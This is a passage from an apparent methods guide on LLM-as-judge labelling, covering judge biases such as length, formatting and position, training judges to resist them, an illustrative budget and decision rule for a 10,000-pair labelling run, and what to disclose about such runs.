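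The remedies also had side effects. Soumik used pairs that deserved a tie and measured bias as the share of verdicts for the response with an irrelevant feature minus the share for the other response. Reasoning reduced Claude's preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49, but the combined strategy raised it to 0.73. The combined strategy also shifted four of the five judges towards longer responses, moving GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.28. Each length result is based on only 50 pairs and has a margin of error of up to about 0.28, so the pattern across judges is better evidence than any one change.

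A pilot should test for position bias by swapping the order of real response pairs. One test used two identical responses and found almost no bias, but a judge can easily call identical responses a tie. The same judges still changed some verdicts when different responses swapped places.

### Training judges to resist bias

A developer who trains the judge can try to remove biases from the model itself. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduces *JudgeBiasBench*, a benchmark that tests judges for twelve biases, including preferences for length, confident language, invented citations and a particular position. For most of them, a language model rewrote pairs that people had already judged, adding the irrelevant feature to the worse response and removing it from the better one. Another model then checked that the better response was still better.

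The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. It ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge. Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor predictor of this share. Two reward models with 83% accuracy had 11.4% and 23.3% of their correct verdicts become wrong.

This measure can exaggerate bias because it leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to correct. With Claude, 384 correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Some of those verdicts might have changed even if the researchers had only repeated the original prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became correct, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

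To reduce the biases, the researchers created examples in which the rejected responses had subtle errors and one of the irrelevant features. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on at least a few hundred explanations from GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Correct verdicts lost | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
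|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 68.3 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 |
| One biased pair per four ordinary | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 |
| Equal numbers of each | 71.3 | 78.2 | 11.9 | 75.2 | 48.0 |

A small number of biased examples halved the loss of correct verdicts but somewhat reduced general accuracy. Adding more made the judge less accurate on RewardBench without making it more resistant to bias.

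The trained judge was also more accurate on the altered pairs than on the original ones, whereas an unbiased judge should do about equally well on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse on the altered pairs, so they probably weren't easier. More likely, the judge learned to treat the irrelevant features as signs of a bad response, because in its extra training examples they appeared only in rejected ones. A policy trained with this judge might then avoid citations or formatting even where they help. Adding the features to the better response instead would test this explanation.

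A pilot that tests a few familiar biases can't show that a judge has no others. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, used a strong model to search for new biases in the explanations that judges gave for their mistakes. Starting from seven known biases, the search found between 14 and 48 for each of seven small open-weight judges, such as a preference for unusual information. Some of these may be chance results, because Lai and colleagues accepted a bias if adding the corresponding feature raised a judge's error rate at all.

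### An illustrative plan for 10,000 pairs

The plan below is an illustration with invented results. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of responses to coding, writing and advice prompts. People label 400 pairs picked at random. The developer uses 200 of these to choose the form of the question and the other 200 to check that choice.

The crossed pilot tests every combination of three judges, two wordings and three formats:

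- a direct comparison, asked in both orders and averaged
- a score from 1 to 5 for each response separately
- a checklist of pass/fail criteria for each response separately

Every format takes two calls per pair. The developer keeps the best combination of judge and wording for each format, then tests these three combinations for form bias on the same 200 pairs.

| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Crossed pilot: 18 combinations × 2 calls × 200 pairs | 7,200 |
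| Exact repeat of the three finalists | 1,200 |
| Order: compare the two orders from the pilot | 0 |
| Scale: make 1 the best score instead of 5 | 400 |
| Yes/no: replace each criterion with its opposite | 400 |
| Anchor: attach a failing earlier score to one response in each pair, chosen at random | 800 |
| Check the chosen form on the other 200 human-labelled pairs | 400 |
| Label the remaining 9,600 pairs | 19,200 |
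| Relabel the 200 pilot pairs at the end | 400 |
| Total | 30,000 |

The anchor test takes 400 calls for the comparison format, because it must be run in both orders, and 200 for each of the other formats, because only one response has to be scored again. The final relabelling would show whether the provider had changed the model during the run.

At the $7.28 per thousand judgments that Lukassen and colleagues paid for Claude Sonnet 5.5, all 30,000 calls would cost about $220, including $73 for the pilot and bias tests. The 400 human labels would cost $400 to $4,000 at Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars each, so there is little reason to save money by testing fewer forms.

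Before comparing forms, the developer should convert every answer into a preference label, so that harmless shifts in both scores don't count. Suppose the finalists give these results:

| Format | Agreement with people | Labels changed by exact repeat | Labels changed by reversing the scale or criteria | Labels changed by the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, both orders | 76% | 4% | Not applicable | 16% |
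| Scores from 1 to 5 | 74% | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Checklist | 68% | 5% | 17% | 9% |

The developer can fix a rule before seeing the results:

1. Drop any form whose agreement with people is more than 5 points below the best. If two forms disagree on 15% of the 200 pairs, the difference in their agreement has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so smaller gaps mean little.
2. Drop any form in which an irrelevant change alters at least 5 points more labels than an exact repeat does, unless the final procedure balances or removes the cause.
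3. Choose the cheapest form that remains.

The checklist fails the first step. The scoring format fails the second, because reversing the scale changes more labels than repeating the scores does, by 9 percentage points. The comparison passes because it already balances the two orders, as long as the developer deletes earlier scores from the prompt. If the scoring format had been much more accurate, averaging both directions of its scale might have been worth the extra calls.

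The developer should also check whether the changed labels favour one kind of response. If 20 labels change and 15 of the changes favour the longer response, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04. A 14–6 split gives 0.12, so a pilot with 20 changed labels can detect only a fairly strong bias.

The pilot's verdicts also show whether a panel would help. If the three judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues' strongest judges did, using all three would triple the cost but provide only as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

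The extra 200 human-labelled pairs are necessary because the best of 18 results probably owes something to luck. With 200 pairs and a true agreement rate of 75%, the standard error is about 3 points. If all 18 combinations were equally good and their errors unrelated, the best would look about 5.5 points better than it is. The actual gap would be smaller because all the combinations are tested on the same pairs. If agreement falls from 76% to 73% on the new pairs, the developer should report 73%.

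### What to publish

AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) asks survey researchers to name the sponsor and who carried out the research, and to publish the exact wording and presentation of their questions and any relevant context that came before them. For a labelling run, that means publishing the whole prompt, including the rubric, any examples and any earlier scores. Reiter and colleagues add the model and its version, the task structure, whether items were given one at a time or in batches, any request for confidence, the temperature and the collection dates. The exact version matters because a provider can point the same model name at a newer model. For this reason, Soumik could not say exactly which version of GPT-4o he had tested.

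Readers also need the forms that the developer tried and rejected, since a result chosen from 18 combinations deserves less trust than one planned in advance. The most useful file would contain the pilot pairs, every judge's answer under every form, the human labels, and the instructions given to the human labellers. For the full dataset, the developer should publish both verdicts or probabilities for each pair, with the order of the responses, and not only the final label. Another researcher could then measure the position bias, try a different rule for ties, or check whether the labels favour longer responses, without paying for new calls.
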